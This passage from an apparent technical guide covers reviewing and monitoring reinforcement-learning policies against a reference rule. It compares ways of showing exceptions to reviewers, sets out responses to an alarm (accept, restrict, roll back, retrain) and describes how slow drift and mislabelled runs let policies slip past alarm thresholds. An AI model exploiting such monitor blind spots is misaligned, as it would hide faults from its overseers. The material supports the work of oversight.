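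Small trees had four or five leaves and large ones nine or ten. Participants answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large or when only the tree of exceptions was. When only the complete tree was large, speeds did not differ significantly. The tree of exceptions never did significantly better, perhaps because people had to keep the memorised rule in mind while reading it. The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing the practice questions, so the results apply mainly to people comfortable with such tasks.

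*I Don't Think So* (2021) describes a method that runs two agents side by side and shows people the moments where the agents disagree most. It reports that people who saw these moments were better at comparing the agents than people who saw a separate summary of each. People were not asked to predict what either agent would do.

It therefore makes sense to show reviewers the exceptions when they are deciding whether a change is acceptable. Someone who has to predict the policy's behaviour should see the whole policy, if it has a short description. Engineers who have worked with a starting rule for years may also find exceptions easier to read than the participants in the maze study did.

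### Choosing what to do

While the investigation continues, the last approved checkpoint can stay in use. There are then four main options, which a team can combine.

**Accepting the change and adopting a new reference rule** is reasonable if the exceptions improve the true outcome, reviewers have read and understood them, and the tests cover the conditions the policy will run in. Future reviewers can then concentrate on new changes. The new reference needs its own baseline and threshold.

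**Restricting the policy to states where people have checked it** means the starting rule takes over everywhere else. This is quick and keeps the improvements that have passed review. But the rule may also be poor in the unchecked states, as Graf and Emami's cooling rule was in cool months. The policy could also bring the system into a situation the rule cannot handle, as when the robot has already taken the wrong branch at the fork. The combined controller therefore needs testing too.

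Returning to an earlier checkpoint suits a clear failure that began at a known point, provided the earlier checkpoint performed well. An alarm can sound some time after the decline starts, so the checkpoint just before the alarm may already be faulty. The team also loses any improvements made after the checkpoint it returns to. If training resumes with the same faulty reward, the failure may well return.

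**Retraining the policy** takes the most time, but it is the only one of the four options that can remove a cause such as a faulty reward or a missing input. Yao and colleagues also show how to limit the number of exceptions during training. Their method counts each time the new policy departs from the old one and keeps the expected total per episode below a chosen limit. On the map, one such limit produced a policy that collected less reward than the best policy but stayed longer in the desired area. Such a limit makes the result easier to review, but it can also exclude good policies that differ from the rule in many places.

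### Keeping the original rule

Adopting a new reference too often can hide slow drift. Suppose a team replaces its reference with the latest thermostat policy every month, and the alarm sounds if rule agreement falls by 5 points. Each month, training raises the heating threshold by 0.4 degrees. With temperatures spread evenly from 15 to 25 degrees, this lowers agreement with the latest reference by only 4 points, so the alarm never sounds. After ten months, the policy heats below 23 degrees instead of 19, and agreement with the original rule is 60%.

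The team can prevent this by comparing every checkpoint with both the current reference and the original rule, with a separate limit for each. When the distance from the original rule exceeds its limit, reviewers should re-examine the whole policy, not just the latest change. They should also have to approve every new reference and record their reasons, so that the reference never updates automatically.

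The alarm threshold can creep upwards in the same way if the team keeps adding recent runs to its set of successful ones. With 19 successful runs and a 5% limit on false alarms, the conformal threshold equals the highest of the 19 peaks. One failed run mislabelled as a success could therefore raise the threshold enough to hide the next failure of the same kind.
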